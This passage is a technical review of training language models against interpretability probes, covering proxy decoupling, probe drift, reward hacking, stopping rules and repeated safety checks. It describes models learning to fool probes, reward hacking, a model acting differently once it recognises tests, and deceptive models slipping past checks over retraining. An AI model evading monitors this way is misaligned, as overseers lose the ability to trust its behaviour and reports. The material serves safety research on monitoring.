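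The probe can also read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model instead of those of the model being trained. The score then depends only on the text the trained model writes, so changes in that model's activations can't raise it unless they change the text. This makes the probe much like an ordinary reward model. Using the frozen copy protects the measurement from drift but gives up one attraction of using internals, because the copy's activations can show whether a claim looks false but not why the trained model made it.

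Byrnes proposes a different separation, based on the brain. People feel bad when they believe that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must somehow respond to beliefs. But Byrnes argues that rewards update a person's desires and don't directly rewrite the beliefs that triggered them. Language models have no such division, so a reward based on their activations can change those same activations. Byrnes later added that a divided system could still, by chance, deceive in a way that the interpretability tool misses, and the reward would then reinforce that deception.

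### The easiest route

When a model can earn a probe's reward either by correcting its errors or by writing text that the probe misjudges, training tends to find whichever is easier. Nanda therefore argues that the probe only has to be harder to fool than the errors are to correct. If the model can't learn to correct them, fooling the probe is the only way to earn more reward, so the probe has to be far more robust.

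Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Nanda helped develop, relies on this argument. Researchers pick a concept that they don't want the model to learn from its training data and find its direction v, scaled to length one. During fine-tuning, they delete that direction from the activations:

h′ = h − (v · h)v.

Later layers now receive the same input no matter how strongly the model represents the concept along v, so strengthening that representation doesn't reduce the loss. Training therefore pushes the model to fit the data in another way, if it can. The researchers stop deleting the direction once training ends. Nanda says the method "seems to somewhat work".

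McGrath describes the opposite case, in which the data can't be learned without the concept. Removing the concept's direction from each training update then eventually fails, because the model learns a new way to represent the concept. McGrath calls the lesson "not fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the calculation that turns errors into weight updates.

The easiest route can change as training continues. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use a standard result about training that maximizes a reward r minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The best model for this objective produces each output y with a probability proportional to

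π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability.

Suppose 30% of the starting model's outputs are real corrections that the probe scores at 0.8, and 1% are errors that it wrongly scores at 1.0. The starting model then produces one such error for every 30 real corrections. At β = 0.1, there is one for every four. At β = 0.05, there are nearly two for each real correction, and at β = 0.02, more than 700. If both kinds of output had the same score, the ratio would never change. A lower β lets the model move further from its starting point, as longer training tends to do. A probe that is safe in a short run may therefore fail in a longer one.

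### Probes as rewards for factual accuracy

Goodfire's main evidence is the work of Prasad and colleagues, who trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct factual errors in its own long answers. One probe marked each checkable claim, and another estimated how likely it was that the model had invented it. When the estimate was high enough, the model had to keep, retract or correct the claim. Two more probes scored the retractions and corrections.

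The reward was that score multiplied by readability and relevance ratings from the original model. The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy, and training lasted 360 steps.

The full system reduced invented claims by 58%. Ten points of that reduction came from the trained model inventing less, even without any correction. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which led it to make fewer errors in the rest of the answer. The corrections themselves removed the other 13. The same monitoring and inserted corrections reduced invented claims by roughly 31% in the original model, so around half of the improvement may not have required training on probes.

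The trained model's answers contained 63.4 checkable claims on average, compared with 63.6 before training, so it wasn't simply making fewer claims. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, a judge model preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time.

However, the final measurement wasn't fully independent of the reward. The same large model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labeled the probes' training data and graded the results, with much the same instructions. An invented claim that Gemini wrongly marked as correct could therefore count as a success in both the reward and the final measurement. Prasad and colleagues checked labels by hand to reduce this risk.

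The model's score on MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2, while its scores on nine other benchmarks changed by at most one point. Prasad and colleagues describe the two models as similar on all the benchmarks, but if they used all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, chance is unlikely to explain a two-point drop. Some of the other benchmarks may not have been sensitive enough to detect a change. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the original model scored 23.3 in their setup, while its developer reported 83.8. With a gap that large, the lower score probably depends on something other than mathematical ability.

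They also tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model's activations, using the probes to choose among 32 corrections while reading either the frozen copy or the trained model. The share of successful corrections and retractions was about the same either way. The comparison used a single random seed, and training had never rewarded the model for changing the activations that the probes read. It shows that little harmful drift occurred as a side effect, but it provides much less evidence about designs in which the probe reads the model being trained.

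### Correcting what preference data teaches

Bhalla and colleagues, also at Goodfire, tried several designs in preference training, where a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They first used SAE features to find concepts that distinguish the preferred answers from the rejected ones. In Dolci, a common public dataset, they found examples that teach models to comply with unsafe requests, and models refused fewer harmful requests after training on it.

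The most reliable correction tested was to replace the reward r with r − λs, where s measures the concept the model is meant to avoid. In tests on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, it was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones.

Many corrections affected more than their targets. When the researchers targeted one kind of formatting, such as bold text, they often reduced the use of tables and emojis too. They could count these by searching for symbols, so the result doesn't depend on a judge model. Some of their linear probes for a single format apparently responded to heavy formatting in general. Training with such a probe could change behaviors that nobody meant to change, even if the probe stayed accurate.

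They had less success with four narrower habits, including flattery in conversations about physics and made-up links in answers on sensitive topics. The best correction reduced all four on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for the made-up links. The researchers think that the other habits are tied to broader ones and that the data contained too few examples to separate them.

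### Whether a fresh probe still works

Much of the disagreement depends on whether fresh probes keep working after training, whether other tools survive, and whether good results last through longer training. In September 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen tested fresh probes in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. They sent gradients through probes that read the model being trained, the design that gives a model the most direct information about the probe.

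If z(h) is a probe's score for a token, with positive values indicating harmful or dishonest text, the loss for that token was

max(0, 1 + z(h)).

The first term reaches zero once the score is −1 or lower. A second term penalized changes on ordinary prompts. The researchers compared frozen probes, probes updated after every training step, and probes refitted from scratch after every step. Detectors used one linear probe, several probes, or nonlinear probes.

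The experiments on harmful requests used Mistral 7B Instruct, which has no built-in moderation, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct without its refusal behavior. With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but the models' harmfulness leveled off and stayed above 0.40 in every case on StrongREJECT, a scale from 0 to 1 for how much an answer helps with a harmful request. Harmful and harmless answers remained distinguishable inside the model, but the frozen probes no longer flagged the harmful ones.

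Updating the probes lowered harmfulness substantially, and refitting them from scratch had a similar effect. The models kept at least 95% of their average score on three ability tests, although those tests had fewer than 500 questions in total. At the checkpoints the researchers selected, at most 1% of answers were explicit refusals. Models often reinterpreted harmful requests as harmless ones, for example by treating a request about a bomb as a request for a recipe. Many answers, especially from Mistral, were broken text. A low harmfulness score therefore didn't always mean the model had learned to respond well.

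The honesty results were better. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B and used 100 prompts from the MASK test to measure how often it stood by its stated beliefs under pressure. Honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, 0.70 with several nonlinear probes and 0.75 with several linear ones. The answers stayed coherent and often challenged false premises. The researchers apparently chose the best checkpoint using the same 100 prompts, which may have inflated these scores somewhat. The differences among the three probe setups could also be due to chance.

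They then trained new linear probes on the finished models. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer for models trained with continuously updated probes.

| Model and property | Before training | After training on one linear probe | After training on several nonlinear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

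These results count against the prediction that refitting would soon make models unreadable. Fresh probes also worked after training on frozen probes, as Nanda had guessed. But the updated probes' directions had turned by up to about 90 degrees, so an inspector would need labeled examples to train a new probe. Such examples are easy to find for harmful text but may not exist for rarer kinds of misbehavior.

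The main test used answers from fixed datasets, not the trained models' own answers. It shows that a trained model still represents the difference between harmful and harmless text that it processes, but not that a fresh probe would catch the model's own remaining lies. On the MASK data, which the researchers used to measure honesty, fresh probes didn't work well even before training. Their AUROC was 0.73 then, and changed little afterwards, to 0.72 or 0.69.

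Each score also comes from the layer that gave the best result. When the researchers refitted the probes from scratch during training, some later layers did become harder to read.

### Whether other tools survive

Training on one kind of measurement could leave that kind working but make another less reliable. The September study is somewhat reassuring because linear probes still worked after training against nonlinear ones. The researchers also deleted directions linked to refusal, which normally makes a model comply with harmful requests. This raised ordinary Llama's StrongREJECT score from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of the models trained on updated probes by −0.03 to +0.07.

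This is good news for anyone worried about attackers, but it makes the model harder to understand or control because a familiar direction no longer has its usual effect. The trained models rarely refused explicitly, so there may have been little refusal for the method to remove.

Bhalla and colleagues found clearer damage to a tool, in this case a steering vector for refusal. They steered a model toward refusal while it learned from preferred answers, hoping to strengthen that behavior. After training, the vector had less effect. A vector recomputed from the trained model was also weaker, though by less, so drift away from the original direction can't fully explain the loss. They suggest that the data trained the model to comply rather than refuse, and that the model learned to bypass the steering. When they steered on the rejected answers instead, which put less pressure on the model to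 learn compliance, the vector kept more of its effect.

McGrath proposes using one set of tools for training and another for testing. The training tools must use little compute because developers run them at every step. SAEs may be suitable. A developer tests a finished model only once before release, so the testing tools could be slower and might include activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. McGrath concedes that if all the tools depend on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts, training could make several of them fail at once. None of these studies tested an activation oracle after training on a probe.

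### Whether the results last under longer training

The September experiments were short. Each harmfulness run had 50 steps of 16 answers, or 800 answers and at most about 205,000 tokens. The honesty runs had 30 steps. The researchers leave open what would happen under stronger optimization.

Goodfire's runs were much longer, and McGrath says the approach held up over billions of tokens. But the reward probes there read a frozen copy of the model, which protected them from changes in the model being trained. Nobody has yet done runs that long with probes that read the model being trained, so the two results together don't show that this would work.

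Prasad and colleagues say that, in their experiment, learning the task was easier for the model than evading the probe, but that further optimization could plausibly change this. The rate of successful corrections was still rising at step 360, so the run ended before any decoupling, and we can't tell from it how much more training decoupling would have taken. Yeung and Ramaswamy's arithmetic model learned within 100 steps to give wrong answers that satisfied its probe, even though the probe read regularly updated copies of the model.

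*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares repeated training to natural selection. Each round removes the bad behaviors a tool detects, and further training for ability produces new ones. After many rounds, the remaining bad behaviors are the ones the tool misses. By this argument, a tool could pass every test after one round and still fail after many.

The post would allow such training if the company also published the model as it was before that training, made it equally available, and ran its safety evaluations on it. This would preserve a model that had never been trained on the tools. But evaluations of the earlier version could not reveal problems that the later training introduced.

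## Tests that detect decoupling and identify its cause

A developer who optimizes a proxy can tell whether the target behavior has stopped improving by measuring that behavior. Finding out why usually requires changing one thing at a time, such as the direction of a push or the probe that reads the model, and comparing the result with what each explanation predicts. The table gives these predictions for cases where a single explanation accounts for the whole failure.

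| Test | Selection on error | Correlation without causation | Limited range | Drift under training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plot proxy and behavior as pressure rises | Behavior lags, and may fall, as n grows | Steering raises only the proxy | Behavior rises, then levels off or falls, with steering strength | Gap widens with training steps |
| Push in random directions of equal length | Doesn't apply | Proxy's direction does no better | Proxy's direction does better at low strength | Proxy's advantage changes during training |
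| Make a small push before and after optimization | Doesn't apply | No effect either time | Helps at first, but not on top of a strong push | Effect along the old direction weakens |
| Compare frozen and refitted probes | No difference, since the model is unchanged | No clear prediction | No difference on unsteered text | Refitted probe does better if the representation moved |
| Rescore the chosen outputs with an independent probe | Scores drop | Scores stay high if both probes read the same by-product | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
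| Look for collapsed output | Usually absent | Usually absent | Common at high strength | Often absent |

A held-out measure is not in the table because all four explanations predict the same result for it: the behavior falls behind the proxy.

### Plotting both curves

In a strength sweep, researchers should plot the proxy and the behavior together, starting from zero strength. They can cover a wide range in few steps by doubling the strength after the first nonzero value, then add points around the apparent peak.

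Noise can produce a peak where none exists. Suppose ten strengths all have a true success rate of 80%, and researchers test each one on its own set of 100 prompts. The best of the ten will score about 86% on average, and the curve will seem to fall away from it. Researchers should retest the apparent peak and a higher strength on new prompts.

For training runs, *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal-reasoning models, proposes two running measures. One is the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward over a recent window of steps. It should stay near 1, and it drifts toward 0 or below when the two decouple. But it can also drop because training has converged and neither reward varies much anymore. The other measure is a gap,

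gap = (rise in proxy reward) − α × (rise in true reward),

where α converts true reward into units of proxy reward. The researchers estimate α from the first 10% of the run, assuming that the two rewards rise together during that period. In one of Yeung and Ramaswamy's runs, described under the drift explanation, they separated almost at once. Noise in the measured true reward also makes the estimate of α too small. If half of the early variation is noise, α comes out at half its proper value, and the gap grows even when nothing is wrong.

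### Random directions of equal length

Adding a vector along the proxy's direction raises the proxy but also disturbs the activations. Adding a random vector of the same length also disturbs them but barely changes the proxy. In 4,096 dimensions, for example, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.016 with the proxy's direction.

If pushing along the proxy's direction improves behavior no more than pushing along random directions, that supports the correlation explanation. If both kinds of push start to harm behavior at the same strength, general disruption is the likely cause. If only the proxy's direction does harm at that strength, the cause is more specific, such as a rival token that the push boosts even more than the right answer.

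A single random direction is a poor control. In their steering tests, Yeung and Ramaswamy found that the results for two random directions differed by more than the effect they were looking for. When a proxy direction is compared with 19 random directions and is no better than they are, it has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking first.

Two vectors of the same length can disturb a model by different amounts when added to its activations. Shafran and Geva found that about 1% of directions account for most of the effect on a model's output, so many random vectors barely affect it. A tougher control is the difference between the average activations of two random batches of ordinary text, scaled to the same length, because it tends to point in the directions along which activations vary most. The "random" steering vectors of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, by contrast, point toward a concept, because each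 is the average activation for that concept minus the average for randomly generated text.

### Causal tests before and after optimization

Before optimizing a proxy, researchers can shift it by no more than its normal variation across ordinary prompts and check whether behavior changes. If behavior doesn't change, and the test was large enough to detect a useful effect, this suggests that the proxy is a by-product rather than a cause of the behavior. If behavior improves, the proxy has some influence near its usual values. A failure under larger shifts would then be consistent with the relationship holding only within the proxy's usual range.

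Repeating the small push after training helps identify drift. If the push no longer works along the original direction but works along a refitted one, the representation has moved. If it works along neither, the model may have lost the information or stopped using it.

Best-of-n selection involves no intervention, so it needs a different test. Researchers can rescore the winning outputs with a second probe trained on different examples. In the equal-noise example under the statistical explanation, the best of 100 outputs scores 3.55 on average with the first probe, but would score only about 1.77 with a second probe that has independent errors of the same size. If the score doesn't drop, either the errors are small or both probes make the same ones, for example by scoring a confident style too highly.

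Researchers also have to decide which effect they are testing for. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes expressing a concept from relying on it. A model that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender without using it in the decision. A model that refuses a harmful request has to rely on recognizing the harm without expressing it in its answer. So a probe that detects gender or harm doesn't show that the model is misbehaving. To test reliance, researchers have to change the concept and see whether the decision changes.

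### Frozen and refitted probes

During training, a frozen probe's score can change because the model writes different text or because the same text produces different activations. A saved copy of the original model is enough to separate the two. Let s₀(y) be the probe's score for text y when it reads the original model, and sₜ(y) its score when it reads the model after t steps. If the model used to write y₀ and now writes yₜ, then

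sₜ(yₜ) − s₀(y₀) = [s₀(yₜ) − s₀(y₀)] + [sₜ(yₜ) − s₀(yₜ)].

The first bracket is the effect of the new text, and the second is the effect of the new activations.

Activations can drift even when the outputs look fine. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes a run in which a probe-based penalty completely suppressed reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. The representation still drifted throughout the run. By step 400, the drift was about half as large as in runs where the representation drifted and the model did hack. The researchers compared the probe's performance on stored examples of hacking before and after the run, and concluded that the probe would probably misclassify later hacks. This was only one run, but it supports their advice to track drift regardless of the outputs.

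When a frozen probe fails, the size of the repair it needs indicates what went wrong. Sometimes a new threshold is enough. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the frozen probe's average score fell for both harmful and harmless answers, until the harmful ones no longer crossed the threshold. If the direction has also changed, the probe needs refitting.

A refitted linear probe can also fail when the information is still in the activations. Suppose a model stores a harmful request as (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and a harmless one as (1, −1) or (−1, 1), with each version equally common. Both kinds of request are symmetric around (0, 0), so every linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5. But the product of the two numbers is 1 for every harmful request and −1 for every harmless one, so a probe that can multiply them is always right.

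Fel and colleagues at Goodfire propose five levels of monitoring to tell whether a concept has moved, disappeared from a layer or survived only in nonlinear form. In an image experiment, two methods of removing a concept from the activations left traces that a quadratic probe could detect. In most of their settings, though, a refitted linear probe was enough. The original probe stayed largely reliable when training used its score only as a reward, but in their reward-hacking experiments it degraded substantially when gradients also passed through the score. This is evidence against the view of the commenter on Nanda's post, who expected reinforcement learning to do more damage than gradients.

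### Held-out measures and what they cost

Internal tests can suggest why a proxy failed, but researchers still need a held-out measure of the behavior. *EvalStop* (2026) compared rules for stopping reinforcement learning when a model starts to over-optimize its reward. A rule based on an evaluation signal stopped 1.5% of healthy runs, and 98.3% of the runs it stopped were over-optimizing. A rule that stopped runs when the training loss leveled off stopped 38.3% of the over-optimizing runs and 24.7% of the healthy ones, because the loss levels off at about the same time in both. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends held-out human judgments together with adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks.

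Direct checks need many prompts. To detect a change in success rate from p₁ to p₂ with 80% power at a 5% significance level, each setting needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Reliably detecting a fall from 80% to 75% takes about 1,100 prompts per setting, or 11,000 graded answers for a sweep of ten strengths. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes only about 290 prompts per setting, but a fall to 78% takes about 6,500. With 100 prompts per setting, roughly the size of Yeung and Ramaswamy's steering tests, researchers would detect the fall to 75% only about 13% of the time.

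Using the same prompts at both settings can reduce the number of prompts needed. If 10% of answers change from right to wrong and 5% change from wrong to right, about 470 prompts are enough to detect the five-point fall.

Checks that need little compute can also help developers decide when to run more demanding ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, suggests measuring every 25 to 50 steps how far a model's predictions on neutral prompts have moved from the base model's. It reserves attention measurements for selected checkpoints and calls these measurements a "causal clue, not proof".

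### Warning signs in the output

Some failures can be detected without grading answers. Taimeskhanov and colleagues name two signs of excessive steering: probability collapses onto a few tokens, and the output stops depending on the prompt.

Collapse alone can be harmless, since a model that is sure of the right answer also puts most of its probability on one token. It is a problem when the model favors the same token for every prompt. To measure this, researchers can average the model's predictions over all prompts, calculate the KL divergence of each prompt's prediction from that average, and take the mean. If 16 prompts each need a different one-word answer, a model that gives all 16 correctly with complete certainty scores 4 bits, while a model that ignores the prompt scores 0, however confident it is.

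Normal-looking output is weak evidence that a proxy still works. Goyal and Daumé's more easily jailbroken models and Yeung and Ramaswamy's confident but wrong solutions both show this.

### Distance from familiar activations

Activations may reveal a problem that the text doesn't. A common measure of how unusual an activation h is, the Mahalanobis distance d, comes from

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ),

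where μ is the average familiar activation and Σ records how activations vary around it. If they typically vary by 10 units in one direction and by 1 in another, a shift of 5 units is ordinary in the first direction and extreme in the second.

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) used this distance to detect reward hacking. They measured how far, inside the reward model, each response written after reinforcement learning was from the responses the language model wrote before that training. They flagged a response if, assuming a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of ordinary responses should be as far away. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 judged to be reward hacking appeared as outliers. The share of flagged responses rose as hacking emerged, so they suggest using it to decide when to stop training.

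They also trained models with a penalty on the distance, and the flagged share stayed low. That is weak evidence of less hacking, because training had targeted the distance itself. GPT-4's comparisons of the answers also favored the penalty, which is better evidence. A large distance doesn't necessarily mean a bad response, since a useful new behavior can be just as unfamiliar.

Distance can also control how strongly to steer. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method called COBRAS. It treats activations as points on a sphere because their lengths vary little. In four models, the standard deviation was 2.5% to 7.3% of the average length. "Riemannian" refers to the geometry of curved surfaces such as spheres. COBRAS moves each activation along the sphere toward examples of the desired behavior and away from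 examples of the undesired one.

Before steering, it also measures how close the prompt's activation is to those examples. If r is the share of reference prompts that are closer, COBRAS multiplies the steering step by

g = min(1, (1 − r) / (1 − p)),

where p sets the point at which steering starts to weaken. At p = 0.7, a prompt with r up to 0.7 gets full steering, one with r = 0.85 gets half, and one that is farther away than every reference prompt gets none.

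The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. Dalili and colleagues fitted the steering on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, and measured the percentage of answers that were both truthful and informative. They then tested accuracy on unrelated math and general-knowledge questions. CAA is ordinary steering with a difference of averages, and its gate is simpler and uses the distance to nearby examples.

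| Method | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43.0 | 48.7 | 61.6 |
| COBRAS without gate | 68.1 | 1.3 | 48.5 |
| COBRAS with gate, p = 0.8 | 64.8 | 48.6 | 61.6 |
| CAA without gate | 61.0 | 15.8 | 59.8 |
| CAA with simpler gate | 58.6 | 48.9 | 61.6 |

The gates restored almost all of the lost ability, mostly by turning the steering off, and reduced the gain on TruthfulQA by a few points. At p = 0.7, COBRAS kept 7% of the usual steering on GSM8K and essentially none on MMLU. Those prompts also had a different format from TruthfulQA's, so the gate may have been responding partly to format. On Natural Questions, a set of search queries prompted with the TruthfulQA instruction, COBRAS kept 50%.

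Results with the simpler gate depend heavily on its cutoff. Raising the cutoff from the 98th to the 99.5th percentile of the reference distances improved COBRAS's TruthfulQA score from 65.5% to 69.2% but reduced its GSM8K accuracy from 47.5% to 11.6%.

Both gates depend on the prompt's activation before steering, and their values stay fixed for the whole answer. They can weaken steering on an unfamiliar prompt, but they can't detect when a push is too strong for a familiar one. To detect that, researchers need to measure the activation after the push. Measuring it at every strength would also test Xu and colleagues' proposal that steering fails as activations leave their usual surface. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) also tries to repair the steered activation. It adds noise, then removes it with a diffusion model trained on ordinary activations. The aim is to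 make the activation familiar again without losing the concept.

### Stopping before the turn

Researchers who can't check behavior often can try to calculate when to stop optimizing the proxy. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman et al., 2024) derives a stopping rule for small simulated environments, such as a grid that an agent walks through. The paper describes an agent's policy by a vector η, which records how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The expected reward is η · R, where R lists the reward for each action in each state. The vectors for all possible policies fill a shape with flat faces.

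Training moves η in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. Inside the shape, this also raises the true reward if the two rewards' directions are less than 90 degrees apart. When η reaches a face, it has to move along that face, which can lower the true reward.

Suppose x can't exceed 1 and y can't exceed 2. The proxy reward is x + 0.5y and the true reward is x − 0.2y, so their gradients are about 38 degrees apart. Starting from (0, 0), training moves in a straight line to (1, 0.5), where the proxy is 1.25 and the true reward is 0.9. Since x can't increase further, training then raises only y. At (1, 2), the proxy reaches 2 but the true reward falls to 0.6.

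Karwowski and colleagues tested randomly generated rewards in several kinds of environment, which gave 30,400 data points. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure includes falls of any size and depends on how they generated the proxies, so it isn't an estimate for language models.

Their rule needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the two rewards. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of movement in η drops below sin θ times the length of the part of the proxy's reward vector that can affect which policies are better. In the example, with θ at 38 degrees, the threshold is 0.69. The proxy gains 1.12 per unit on the way to the face and 0.5 along it, so training stops at (1, 0.5), the best point on the path.

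The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it often stopped too early because it guards against the worst true reward that θ allows. If the true reward in the example were 0.44x + 0.92y, which is just as far from the proxy on the other side, stopping at the face would yield 0.9 out of a possible 2.28. In the experiments, early stopping lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

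The rule would be hard to apply to a language model because its action frequencies are much harder to calculate. Its guarantee no longer holds if the true angle is larger than θ. It also assumes that the proxy reward for a given action never changes. A probe can meet that condition if it reads a frozen copy of the model, but generally not if it reads the model being trained.

Later papers propose safer objectives so that training doesn't have to stop early. Karwowski and colleagues had already proposed one that maximizes the worst true reward within the angle. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in terms of proxies that correlate with the goal, and uses that definition to develop a method for reducing it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a worst-case reward, using a classifier to estimate the action frequencies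 it needs. These methods still assume something about how closely the proxy and the goal are related, and checking that assumption requires some measurement of the goal.

### Proxy tasks that fail silently

Researchers can also over-optimize a measure of their own progress. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind recommends judging interpretability research by proxy tasks, objective tasks that stand in for a larger goal such as making advanced AI safe. The team would use a task only if success on it would convince them they had made progress toward the goal.

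They reached this view after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They had judged SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt activations from a few active features, but now think they learned far more from practical tasks. For example, they had predicted that probes built on SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

A critic objected in 2026 that the approach gives researchers no way to notice when a proxy task has stopped tracking its goal. The team's remedy is to attack their own proxy tasks regularly and adjust any that fail. The critic asked when and how this should be done, and who should do it, but didn't propose a method. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* complains more broadly that pursuing measurable results crowds out attempts to understand models. Commenters on the DeepMind post debated whether practical goals discourage curiosity-driven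 science, but that debate doesn't answer the critic's questions.

Interventions can help show when a test score no longer tracks behavior. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behavior, the rate unexpectedly fell to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. To conclude that the original score had stopped tracking behavior, researchers also need to rule out that any steering of the same strength would cause misbehavior, which they can do by comparing the result with steering in random directions.

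A result of 0% looks suspicious, but researchers might have accepted a fall from 8% to 5% as ordinary progress. They should therefore run such checks on a schedule as well as when a result looks odd. It would also help if people with no stake in the proxy's success ran them.

### When a check becomes a target

Regular checks create a problem when developers use the results to choose between models, because the developers are then optimizing for high scores on the checks. Suppose 20 versions of a model all have a true success rate of 80%, and developers test each one on a separate set of 1,100 prompts. The highest score will be about 82% by luck.

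Suppose a training process produces only deceptive models, and a check has an independent 10% chance of missing each one. If developers retrain whenever the check catches a model, there is a 90% chance that a deceptive model will pass within 22 attempts. Blind spots in the check can do more harm than these random misses.

Developers can record how many versions they tried and save one test for the end. But if they retrain after the model fails that test and then run it again, they are selecting on it too. New prompts would correct for lucky scores on the old ones, but not for a flaw in the judge or the probe, which would affect scores on the new prompts as well.
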